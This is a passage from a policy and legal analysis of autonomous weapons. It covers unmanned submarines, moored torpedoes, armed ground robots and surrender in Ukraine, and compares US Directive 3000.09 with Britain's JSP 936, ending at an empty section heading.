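The first of these is a lost-link rule that predates the Pentagon's by more than a century. The convention also forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping. States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

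Read strictly, the convention's rules on mines cover only automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Modern influence mines react to a ship's sound, magnetic field or pressure instead. But *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, concludes that the treaty has influenced the customary law on sea mines, which binds states more widely.

### A mine that fires a torpedo

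A moored torpedo that selects its own target is the hardest weapon to classify. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR, which the Navy called a mine, was a capsule anchored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. When its sensors detected a submarine, it released the torpedo, which then searched for the target. The Navy has also worked on a successor, Hammerhead, for large unmanned submarines to lay.

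The Navy has a reasonable case for its label, because people choose where the weapon goes, it stays there until a target comes within range, and navies have long treated such weapons as mines. But it reaches much farther than an ordinary mine. If an influence mine is dangerous within 50 metres, it threatens less than one hectare. A moored torpedo with a reach of 5 km threatens about 79 square kilometres, or 10,000 times as much, so the commander who chooses its position decides much less about what it will hit.

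The directive does not define "mine", so calling the weapon a mine could be enough to avoid the senior review. An armed submarine could wait on the seabed for a month and then fire the same torpedo at the same target, but if its software selected the target, it would need the review simply because it is not called a mine.

A better test would be whether the weapon can pursue a target beyond where people left it. If it can, the Pentagon should review it as an autonomous weapon and also apply the rules on mines, because warnings to shipping and automatic deactivation would still be useful after three officials had approved the weapon. The torpedo must already become harmless if it misses, whatever the Navy calls the capsule.

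### Launching torpedoes at ships

Under the directive, a torpedo attack by an unmanned submarine is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target ship, and autonomous if the submarine may attack any frigate of a given class within a defined area.

Crewed submarines often guide torpedoes through a wire, and the directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand. A torpedo fired by an unmanned submarine that is out of contact would not qualify for this exclusion, because the submarine's software would be guiding it instead of a person.

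The American sea services' *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Marine Corps, *NWP 1-14M/MCTP 11-10B/COMDTPUB P5800.7A*, 2022) sets out the law of naval warfare. Submarines follow essentially the same rules as surface warships. They may attack enemy warships and naval auxiliaries without warning anywhere outside neutral territory. Enemy merchant ships are lawful targets only in some circumstances, for instance if they sail in a convoy with enemy warships or persistently refuse an order to stop.

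A submerged vehicle can hardly order a ship to stop, let alone search it. It would also have trouble recognising legally protected ships, such as hospital ships, because sonar can't detect their white paint and red crosses or crescents. Limiting targets to warships with distinctive sounds would avoid many of these problems, though a damaged engine or a decoy could still cause the software to misidentify a ship.

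Confining the submarine's attacks to a set area does not solve the problem either, because under the Handbook a protected ship "does not lose protection by crossing an imaginary line drawn in the ocean". A navy can warn shipping to stay out of an area, but it still can't program a submarine to attack everything that enters.

Two other duties are difficult without a crew. An attacker must stop when an enemy warship clearly surrenders, for example by raising a white flag or by stopping its engines and answering signals. Sonar may detect that the engines have stopped, but a ship could also stop them to listen for submarines. After an attack, submarines must search for survivors as far as military circumstances permit, or else pass on their location at the first opportunity. An unmanned submarine can't take anyone aboard, and a report would reveal its position while the enemy is looking for it.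 It could release a buoy that transmits the survivors' location an hour later, once the submarine has moved away. Planners would have to decide on this before departure and accept that survivors in cold water could die during the delay.

### Striking a ship in port

A ship at a pier is a simpler target because people can identify it beforehand and the vehicle only has to reach a known place. On 15 December 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) claimed the first successful underwater drone strike on a submarine. It said that a drone called Sub Sea Baby had caused "critical damage" to a Kilo-class submarine in the Russian port of Novorossiysk (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine*, 2025). The submarine reportedly carried four Kalibr cruise missile launchers. Russia's Black Sea Fleet acknowledged an attack but denied that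 it had damaged any ship or submarine.

There is strong evidence of an explosion near the submarine. SBU footage shows a blast at a pier close to where it was docked (Marine Technology News, *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage*, 2025), and SBU images place the submarine just beside the detonation (Plunkett and Barton, *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*, 2025). This does not establish how badly the submarine was damaged. TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* also treats the method of attack as unconfirmed and much about the drone as unknown.

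These accounts also omit who controlled the drone in its final minutes and whether anyone could have called it off. Its category under the American definitions depends on whether Ukrainian officers chose this submarine before launch or left the drone to search the harbour for one, and the explosion would look the same either way.

An enemy submarine in its own port is a clear military target, so an attack on it is much easier to approve in advance than attacks within an area of open sea. But the submarine might leave and a civilian tug might take its berth, so the drone should check that the hull there has roughly the right shape and size. If it doesn't, the drone should not look for another target unless people have approved one.

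### Whether a machine can be a warship

The legal status of an underwater vehicle affects who may interfere with it, where it may travel and, according to some lawyers, whether it may attack. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries that state's external marks. The ship must also be commanded by a commissioned officer and have a crew "under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of it as customary law.

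Under the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, an unmanned system can be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it "by remote or other means". Neither the officer nor the crew has to be aboard. The 2017 edition called these vehicles only "sovereign immune craft".

This works well for a vessel that someone is steering by satellite, but it is less clear that an officer commands a submarine that nobody can contact for two weeks. The Handbook's definition of a military aircraft covers one that a crew has "preprogrammed", but its definition of a warship lacks that word. The phrase "other means" could include programming. The officer would then command mainly through the orders loaded before departure, so their quality would matter legally as well as practically.

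In the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the Naval War College argue that only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, meaning the rights to attack, blockade, capture and search. They therefore think an underwater vehicle that will fight must be designated as a warship or launched from one as an extension of that ship. In the United States, the Chief of Naval Operations makes the designation.

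The paragraph they cite is less strict. It states that warships may exercise these rights, but it also covers their exercise from any platform, "manned or unmanned and however classified", and requires military commanders and personnel to direct it. The quoted words suggest that who gives the orders matters more than what the Navy calls the vehicle. A navy can satisfy both readings by designating armed vehicles as warships and keeping contractors out of decisions to attack.

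Takeo Imura distinguishes three ways to treat an unmanned vessel: as a warship, as a government vessel on non-commercial service, or as an accessory to a conventional warship. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from a Chinese research group on the South China Sea, criticises the Handbook for trying to bring maritime drones under the definition of a warship. The objection has some force, since an American manual can't change a treaty for other states. But the convention does not specify that the commander and crew must be aboard, so the American reading is at least plausible.

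Ships may pass through another state's territorial sea if their passage is innocent, but under the Handbook this right does not extend to submerged vessels. An unmanned submarine would have to surface to exercise it, even if it had warship status.

### The glider that China took in 2016

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The glider was unarmed and collected data such as temperature and salinity. The USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was nearby to recover the glider. The Bowditch's crew asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it.

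The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded its return. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships. China gave the glider back five days later without accepting the American legal argument.

The glider would hardly have qualified as a warship, but the current Handbook treats every unmanned system of the US Navy as sovereign property with immunity from foreign jurisdiction, whether or not it is a warship. The law of the sea convention is less clear, because it gives government ships immunity on the high seas without defining "ship". National definitions can be broad. New Zealand's includes every kind of "boat or craft used in navigation", according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. Even if the glider was not a ship, it was American government property, and China had no obvious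 right to keep it.

In a war between the two countries, China could have kept or destroyed the glider, since enemy military equipment can be captured. Under Parmley and Pedrozo's rule, an armed glider launched from the Bowditch would have needed its own designation as a warship before it could attack, because the Bowditch is a naval auxiliary, not a warship.

The incident also shows how little immunity protects a machine in practice. A few sailors in a small boat can lift a glider out of the water without having to confront a crew. Navies therefore have good reason to protect the data and weapons on board against tampering, and to decide beforehand what a vehicle should do when someone picks it up. A self-destruct charge could kill the sailors handling the vehicle, which would be a very serious response to the theft of a sensor in peacetime.

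### The large vehicles and their published rules

Navies have disclosed much more about the size and cost of their large underwater vehicles than about who may authorise them to attack.

| Vehicle | What is public | Published rule on using force |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, United States | Boeing delivered the first in December 2023. It is about 26 m long with its payload section, and the Navy wanted it for laying mines. | Directive 3000.09 would cover torpedoes but excludes the mines |
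| Ghost Shark, Australia | The 2025 order is worth A$1.7 billion over five years and covers dozens of vehicles. | No specific rule appears to be public |
| Excalibur, United Kingdom | A 12-metre test vessel that the Royal Navy named in 2025. | Only the general standard of "appropriate human oversight" |
| HSU-001 and AJX002, China | China paraded the first in 2019 and the larger AJX002 in September 2025. | No specific rule appears to be public |
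| Sub Sea Baby, Ukraine | The SBU says it used the drone at Novorossiysk. | No specific rule appears to be public |

Orca is the clearest example of the gap in American policy. If it lays ordinary mines, the directive does not cover the weapons that will eventually attack ships. The same exclusion could apply to Hammerhead, whose torpedo chases its target for kilometres. The Navy may have stricter internal orders, but outsiders can't tell whether a commander would have to approve each minefield, each target type or only the mission.

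In 2025, operators in Australia controlled the unmanned submarine Excalibur while it was in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. Distance is therefore no great obstacle to remote control while a vehicle can reach a satellite. But once the vehicle dives too deep to use an antenna, an operator on a ship directly above it may have less control than the operators in Australia had.

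## Armed ground robots among soldiers and civilians

An armed ground robot is more likely to encounter people than an unmanned submarine, which can spend weeks without meeting anyone. On a single street, the robot may pass a friendly patrol, a wounded enemy and a family in a cellar, and its operator has to tell them apart through a camera mounted close to the ground.

### What makes land harder

Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop these machines. A soldier can look over a wall to see what is behind it, but a robot's crew may have to guess or wait for an aerial drone.

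Sight lines are also short. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, or about 4 metres per second. If someone steps out of a doorway 8 metres ahead of a robot moving at that speed, the crew has about two seconds to react before it reaches that person, and less if the video arrives late.

Hills and ruins can block a radio signal even without jamming. Jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits how far the robot can go, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, while supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km or more. Crews therefore switch between radio, cable, Starlink satellites and relays on aerial drones. Starlink's uplink is often too slow for continuous video from an armed robot, so a crew may still be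 able to fire when the video is too poor to justify it.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. A ground robot with a machine gun will mostly aim at people, whose status can change faster than a warship's. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands can stop being a lawful target within a second.

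### Who drives and who fires

People still drive most ground robots by remote control. RAND reports that their autonomy tends to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that software has identified. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Droid TW, an armed robot from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, uses AI to identify targets for its 7.62 mm machine gun. But Bidochko writes that Ukrainian operators still make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics, which makes such machines, estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

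*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of who opens fire with armed ground robots. It describes mock battles fought in 2024 by the US Army's first robot platoon, an experimental unit of 18 infantry soldiers. Each armed robot had an operator and a team leader, who was also the gunner. The sergeant leading the ground section controlled the robots' fire much as a squad leader controls machine guns, setting the rate and keeping the objective under continuous fire. The section needed nine people for three armed robots and two robot dogs used only for scouting.

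This arrangement keeps a person in the loop for every burst. If the software chose which people to shoot, the robot would need the senior review under Directive 3000.09, even with a supervisor watching.

An Army official once claimed that the directive prohibited robots from using lethal force. The U.S. Army's *Lethality expert* quotes him citing a sentence in the 2012 version that let supervised autonomous weapons engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Under that exception, supervised weapons that select humans as targets were not exempt from review, but they were not banned.

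### What the American texts require

The U.S. Army calls units that mix soldiers and robots human-machine integrated formations. Its slogan for them is "no blood for first contact", meaning a robot should meet the enemy before a soldier does. The same idea is in the March 2025 edition of Field Manual 3-0, the Army's main operations manual, which tells commanders to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to the Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*.

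That instruction settles who goes first, but not who may authorise a robot to fire or what the gunner must see beforehand. No manual devoted to these formations appears to be public. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's combined arms doctrine, said most of the past year's effort had gone into fielding the systems and learning to use them, and that the Army could better determine what doctrine should include as units gained experience. Gen. James Rainey, then in charge of the Army's modernisation, said of ethical decisions in combat, "We're never going to offload that on a robot" (Army Times, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, 2023). This was a statement of intent, and a gunner looking at a blurred picture would need more specific guidance.

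The experimental platoon found that soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots had drawn the enemy's attention, a problem that such a manual should cover. Aerial drones were supposed to go first, followed by ground robots and then soldiers. When soldiers fired too early, they and the robots would end up fighting in the same area, where a gunner relying on a camera could mistake someone on their own side for an enemy. The Army was also still working out its policy for small units using armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they attack.

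In March 2025 the Army planned to field its first integrated platoons by 2027, according to the Washington Times (2025). It has since started training leaders for them. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a three-week pilot course in which students plan an operation as the commander of a company with robots attached. A new office, Mission Autonomy, has teams working with two divisions. One team handles reconnaissance and breaching, and the other target identification and automated requests for artillery fire, according to *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (U.S. Army, 2026).

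The Army's main attempt at a purpose-built armed robot went less well. The Robotic Combat Vehicle, planned in light, medium and heavy versions, was meant to scout for crewed armoured vehicles and guard their flanks. Its operators would ride in those vehicles. The Army hoped that AI might eventually let one operator control several robots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In 2025 a two-star general told staff that the Army expected to halt the programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

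By August 2025 the Army had replaced it with an effort to adapt commercial vehicles for no more than $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. The October 2026 order to speed up autonomous combat vehicles came little more than a year after that change.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia tested the Uran-9, a large tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, in combat in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from one of the Russian defence ministry's institutes listed its faults at a conference. Operators had lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. In built-up areas they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, instead of several kilometres. The cannon sometimes fired late or not at all, and the vehicle could not fire effectively while moving.

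The short range was probably the worst fault for human control. Operators had to stay close enough to be in danger, which removed much of the reason for using a robot, and they could still lose control of a vehicle with a loaded cannon. The report describes an early version, so it is poor evidence of what Russian robots can do now. Ukraine has mostly avoided the problem by building small, cheap machines that it can afford to lose.

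### Mostly supplies and the wounded

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports a record 31,398 missions in October, or about one every 85 seconds. The number of units using the robots nearly doubled, from 117 in January to 230 in May. By August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots in 2026.

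The vast majority of these missions carry supplies. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground robot battalion, about 95 percent of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. If the same share applied to the October total, about 630 missions would have been combat. This estimate is very rough because one brigade may not be typical and the ministry's count seems to cover mainly supply and evacuation.

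Drones now make many positions too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to approach, so robots do the last part of the journey. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 km away. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. In another rescue, Ukrainian forces lost six robots before the seventh brought back a man who had been trapped for 33 days.

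Ground robots save little manpower. Bidochko writes that each additional machine generally needs another operator, and that a single mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. Losses are also high. The head of Tencore, a robot manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

Figures for Russian losses are less reliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 as of late November, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The two counts may use different definitions, since a hit does not always destroy a vehicle.

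### Armed missions

Some armed robots hold ground. In December 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade said that a robot with a heavy machine gun had defended a position for 45 days, according to Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ* (2026), which relays a Forbes report. Its operator worked from cover, and the robot returned every 48 hours to rearm and recharge. This job is comparatively easy to supervise because the crew can learn what the area normally looks like and where friendly troops are.

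Assaults are harder, because the robot keeps moving into places the crew hasn't seen. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit. The robot had a machine gun with AI-assisted aiming and engaged targets there. The largest reported assault was near Lyman in late October. Russian sources claim that Ukraine sent 28 robots: 18 with pairs of anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight full of explosives. They say Russian drones stopped the attack. Ukraine's command had not confirmed any of this by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026).

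If the number is right, the attack probably needed at least 28 operators, or 56 if each robot had a driver and a gunner, as in the American arrangement. Many of them would have been looking at the same few hundred metres from different angles. If one crew saw a soldier surrender, it would have had to tell all the others within seconds.

### What the law asks of the robot's crew

The law of war protects anyone who is out of the fight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *More on the international law of surrender* (2011), covers people who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule on surrender is also customary law, so it binds countries that have not joined the treaty. DCAF, a Geneva centre on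 security governance, points out that killing someone who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

The article also protects a person who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as out of the fight. A crew therefore can't excuse a shot just because it failed to notice the raised hands. What the crew should have noticed depends partly on what its camera showed. It is less clear how far an armed force may rely on a camera's limits if it chose to fit a poor one.

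Buchan's *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* proposes a three-part test for surrender. The person must do something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight, the other side must reasonably be able to discern this, and the person must submit unconditionally to the captor's authority. A robot's crew faces practical problems with each part, and further problems after taking a prisoner.

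| Task | What a remote crew can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the surrender | Look for raised hands and dropped weapons, and ask an aerial drone for a second view | Smoke, a frozen picture or a low camera hides the signal |
| Accept it | Stop firing and answer by loudspeaker or an agreed movement | The soldier doesn't understand, or another crew keeps attacking |
| Take control | Direct the prisoner along a route and keep watch | The robot can't search anyone for a grenade |
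| Protect the prisoner | Warn nearby units and arrange medical help | A drone from either side attacks the prisoner on the way |

Lawyers have argued for years about whether soldiers can surrender to an aircraft, which can't take them into custody. During the Iraq war, the pilots of an American Apache helicopter killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people on the ground could not surrender to aircraft. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), by the military lawyers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, rejects this as a fixed rule. In their view, a drone operator who meets a soldier, acknowledges the surrender and leads the way to Ukrainian lines is like a lone infantryman sent to collect a prisoner, and the drone doesn't have to be armed.

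Their reasoning applies at least as well to ground robots, because a robot can wait beside a prisoner for hours and may be able to carry a wounded one. But an armed force that accepts a surrender must protect, feed and care for the prisoner. It can't refuse a surrender just because these duties are inconvenient, so it should plan for them before sending robots forward alone.

Guarding prisoners is the weakest part of the plan. Under the Third Geneva Convention, using a weapon against an escaping prisoner is an extreme measure and must follow a warning. A robot with a loudspeaker can give the warning, but if its only weapon is an explosive charge, it has no proportionate way to stop someone from running. Its crew should probably let the prisoner go.

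A robot that chose its own targets would have to recognise surrender without human help. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, expects this to be very difficult because robots form a poor picture of the world from their sensors and the meaning of surrender signals depends on context. A man with his hands above his head may be giving up or climbing out of a trench. Software that recognised only a white flag would miss most of the ways frightened or wounded people try to surrender.

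### The reported surrenders in Ukraine

Ukraine first invited Russian soldiers to surrender to aerial drones. Under its "I Want to Live" programme, a soldier arranges a meeting place by telephone or chatbot, raises both hands when a drone arrives, waits for it to move up and down, and then follows it to Ukrainian troops. Both sides know these signals beforehand, which solves much of the problem of recognising a surrender, but a soldier who meets an armed robot unexpectedly has no such agreement with its crew.

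In the summer of 2025, Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region surrendered to the 3rd Assault Brigade's explosive drones and ground robot. No Ukrainian soldier entered the area of the fighting, according to DroneXL (2026). A video that spread in January 2026 seems to show three Russians leaving a building with raised hands in front of a Droid TW while an aerial drone watches. One appears to be covered in blood. Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* (2026) reports that the three men were then taken to Ukrainian positions and mentions another case in which a robot transported a prisoner.

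In April, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that uncrewed platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time and that its occupants had surrendered (RTÉ, 2026). By far the largest claimed capture was in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the Donbas in which Ukraine dropped remotely controlled robots behind Russian lines. Kyiv says it captured more than 250 soldiers (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026).

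These cases are good evidence that people will surrender to a machine and that its crew can sometimes accept the surrender, but weaker evidence that robots can handle prisoners alone. Oleg Fedorishin, DevDroid's head of research and development, suspects that soldiers were near the robots and that aerial drones were helping, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*. The figure of 250 prisoners covers a whole operation, and public reports don't establish how many of them surrendered to a robot.

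Russian soldiers may not know that they are facing an armed robot. During an assault in 2026, they reported over the radio that a machine gun was firing at them, but did not realise that it was mounted on a robot, according to Antena 3's *Roboți ucraineni trag cu mitraliere grele asupra militarilor ruși* (2026). A soldier in that position might shout to a gunner who isn't there. The robot's remote crew would not hear him unless it had a microphone, and might see only a man moving towards it.

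### Whether robots allow more restraint

Like a drone's crew, a robot's crew risks only a machine when it waits for a better view, so it might show more restraint than infantry. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* in 2010. Fedorishin applies it to surrendering soldiers, who sometimes hide a grenade but would only "destroy some metal" by attacking a robot. DevDroid's armed robots cost $26,000 to $29,000, so even a casualty-averse army should be willing to risk one to avoid killing someone who is giving up.

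The surrenders fit this argument, since each time the crew apparently held its fire long enough for people to give themselves up. But the Ukrainian armed forces and the manufacturers choose which videos to publish, and a video of a robot shooting someone with raised hands would be evidence of a possible war crime. Outsiders don't know how many people tried to surrender and failed, so they can't tell whether robot crews show more restraint than infantry.

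Waiting is also risky, even when the crew is safe. The robot that held a position for 45 days was there instead of infantry, so losing it could have meant losing the position. A stationary robot is an easy target for drones, and a crew that has already lost several robots that week may be under pressure to fire first. Crews of explosive robots have even less room for restraint. During Operation Vivaldi, operators fired on Russian positions from robots and then blew the robots up inside the fortifications, where there may have been wounded men out of view of any camera.

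When one crew holds its fire, other crews may still attack. In the assault with heavy machine guns, a Russian soldier ran from the robots towards a building, and an aerial drone hit him. Running for cover is not surrender, so the attack may well have been lawful. But if he had been trying to surrender to the robots, the drone's pilot would have had to notice too.

The lower risk may also make commanders more willing to attack. ICRC's *The shifting battlefield* (2025) lists efforts to reduce risk to a force's own troops among the trends that make it harder to protect civilians. A commander who would not send a squad into an inhabited street at night might send a robot, and the people living there could be worse off even if the robot's crew were more patient than the squad. There is little public evidence either way, because most documented robot fighting in Ukraine has been against soldiers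 in positions near the front.

The law alone will not produce the extra restraint. Reeves and Thurnher argue that forces must accept a clear surrender but need not offer the enemy a chance to give up. Commanders would have to order it, for instance by requiring that a robot's crew call on people in a building to come out before it fires, when this would not endanger the crew's own side. Ukraine's Delta software already logs successful robot missions. If crews also had to record every attempt to surrender, including those that ended in a death, the armed forces could check whether the order worked.

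## What other armed forces have written down

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces. Any other country that builds a wingman, a swarm or an armed robot must decide for itself how closely people have to be involved when the machine uses force, who approves a new system, and whether to ban some kinds of weapon. It also matters whether the answers are issued as orders or only as advice. Britain has published far more on these questions than France, Australia, NATO, China, Russia or Israel, which have set out their positions mostly in diplomatic papers and general principles.

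In the United States, a wingman allowed to attack any aircraft of a given model in an area would need the senior review twice. None of the other forces' public texts clearly forbids such a wingman, and only the British text shows who would have to approve it.

### Britain's rule and its exceptions

Britain's main text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It covers nearly all the ministry's AI, from personnel software to weapons, and all its staff, from researchers to the troops who use a system. Much of the text is binding, with "must" marking compulsory steps and "should" marking good practice. But a cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because the ministry was still developing many of the tools that teams need. A team that can't yet meet a requirement has to understand the risk and plan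 how to comply. If compliance is impossible for a particular use, the team may adapt the requirement after assessing the extra risk.

The British standard is "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove calls the standard "appropriate human oversight", but that phrase is weaker because control suggests more than watching. Britain has adopted the phrase that campaigners prefer, but "context-appropriate human involvement" lets the ministry decide what that control means for each system.

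For every agreed use, someone must set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and must review both if the use changes. If a machine has several modes, the team must assess the effects on people in each. Measures must also limit the machine's behaviour, which can be done by place, time or function. For the wingman, these limits could be the boundaries of the area, a time limit and the list of aircraft models. The text does not require a pilot to approve each aircraft.

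The ministry deliberately provides no list of forbidden systems. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so almost any concept could comply if people design and use it well enough. This reasoning works for a logistics program but is less convincing for a drone that hunts people in a town and has no radio link. The obvious ways to restore control are to add a link or stop the drone from choosing people as targets, and either change would make it a different weapon.

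### Approval by risk instead of by category

The Pentagon decides who must approve a weapon mainly by who selects the target. In Britain, the level of approval depends on the likelihood and impact of ethical harm, which teams rate for each use of AI. The service or other organisation running a project oversees approval if the rating is minor or moderate. Major ratings require oversight by the ministry as a whole, for instance by its investment committee. Severe and critical cases go to the Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. Paul Lincoln, then Second Permanent Secretary, told a House of Lords committee that he was responsible to ministers for carrying out the defence AI strategy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Under the published scheme, no military officer has a vote on severe and critical cases, whereas the Vice Chairman of the Joint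 Chiefs takes part in both American reviews.

The rating measures the risk that remains when safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose a swarm's attack on radars would be rated severe without safeguards but only moderate if an operator can call it off. The service itself could then approve the swarm. If an enemy jams the operator's link, the safeguard is gone but the approval still stands. The ministry requires teams to analyse likely failures and security threats, so a careful assessor would include jamming in the rating, but a less careful one could cite the wording to justify leaving it out.

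AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks such as missile strikes, is supposed to get special attention. But on the most natural reading, such a project goes to the ministry's central AI unit only if its ethical risk is high enough, so an armed drone does not automatically go there.

The British policy also covers more kinds of software than the American one. JSP 936 applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images or suggests courses of action, while Directive 3000.09 applies to such software only if it counts as part of a weapon. Where software advises an operator, the team should also identify other sources of information so that it can judge how strongly the software influences the decision. This would have been a sensible precaution for the Patriot crews, who had little other information.

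If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, UK units must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The boards of the main defence organisations must also send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement on the ethics of their AI, with evidence that auditors can check. Each of these organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

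### What Britain has promised not to build

British ministers have said for years that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. According to Forces News, James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, told MPs in 2023 that this did not rule out AI in weapons. How much the policy excludes depends on the definition of "fully autonomous", and British definitions have changed.

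The Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note about future forces, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few weapons, if any, could have met that description in 2018, so a promise not to build them restricted little. The note accepts that autonomy can be a matter of degree. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 saw "some welcome flexibility" in this. By 2024, JSP 936 had replaced the requirement to understand intent with one to act on "high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". A drone that searches for a type of target might well meet this definition, but JSP 936 regulates autonomous systems rather than banning them.

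The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, also from 2024, distinguishes in its glossary between a fully autonomous system, which makes its own decisions in all conditions without supervision, and a "highly autonomous" one, which does so in conditions that an operator has specified. The wingman in the test case is only highly autonomous, because people have set the area and the model of aircraft. If ministers use the terms the same way, their promise does not cover this wingman.

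A second promise, which bans a way of operating weapons rather than a type of weapon, is more useful. Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* notes that the government's 2022 policy recognised as unacceptable any weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, went further in an answer of 23 April 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), and wrote that the ministry "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities that lack such involvement.

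UNA-UK, a charity that campaigns for the United Nations, objected to the 2022 policy because context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". JSP 936 has since partly answered this objection by requiring each team to write down what the phrase means for its own system. The ministry still sets no minimum level of involvement, and the public cannot check these documents unless the ministry releases them.

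The ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, and in June the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require taking the person out of the decision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets.

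JSP 936 does not explicitly contain this requirement. The officials may have meant an unpublished rule, or they may consider a human choice of target the only form of involvement that has been appropriate so far. In the second case, the ministry could relax its practice without changing the public text, simply by deciding that some contexts need less human involvement.

The government that took office later in 2026 has "doubled down on its ambitions for AI", according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Pollard still insists that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and Britain has joined the consensus on drafting a UN document about these weapons, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Overton warns in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) that the ministry fails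 to record civilian harm. Without such records, it could hardly tell whether attacks with less human involvement had killed more civilians.

### What a British supervisor has to go on

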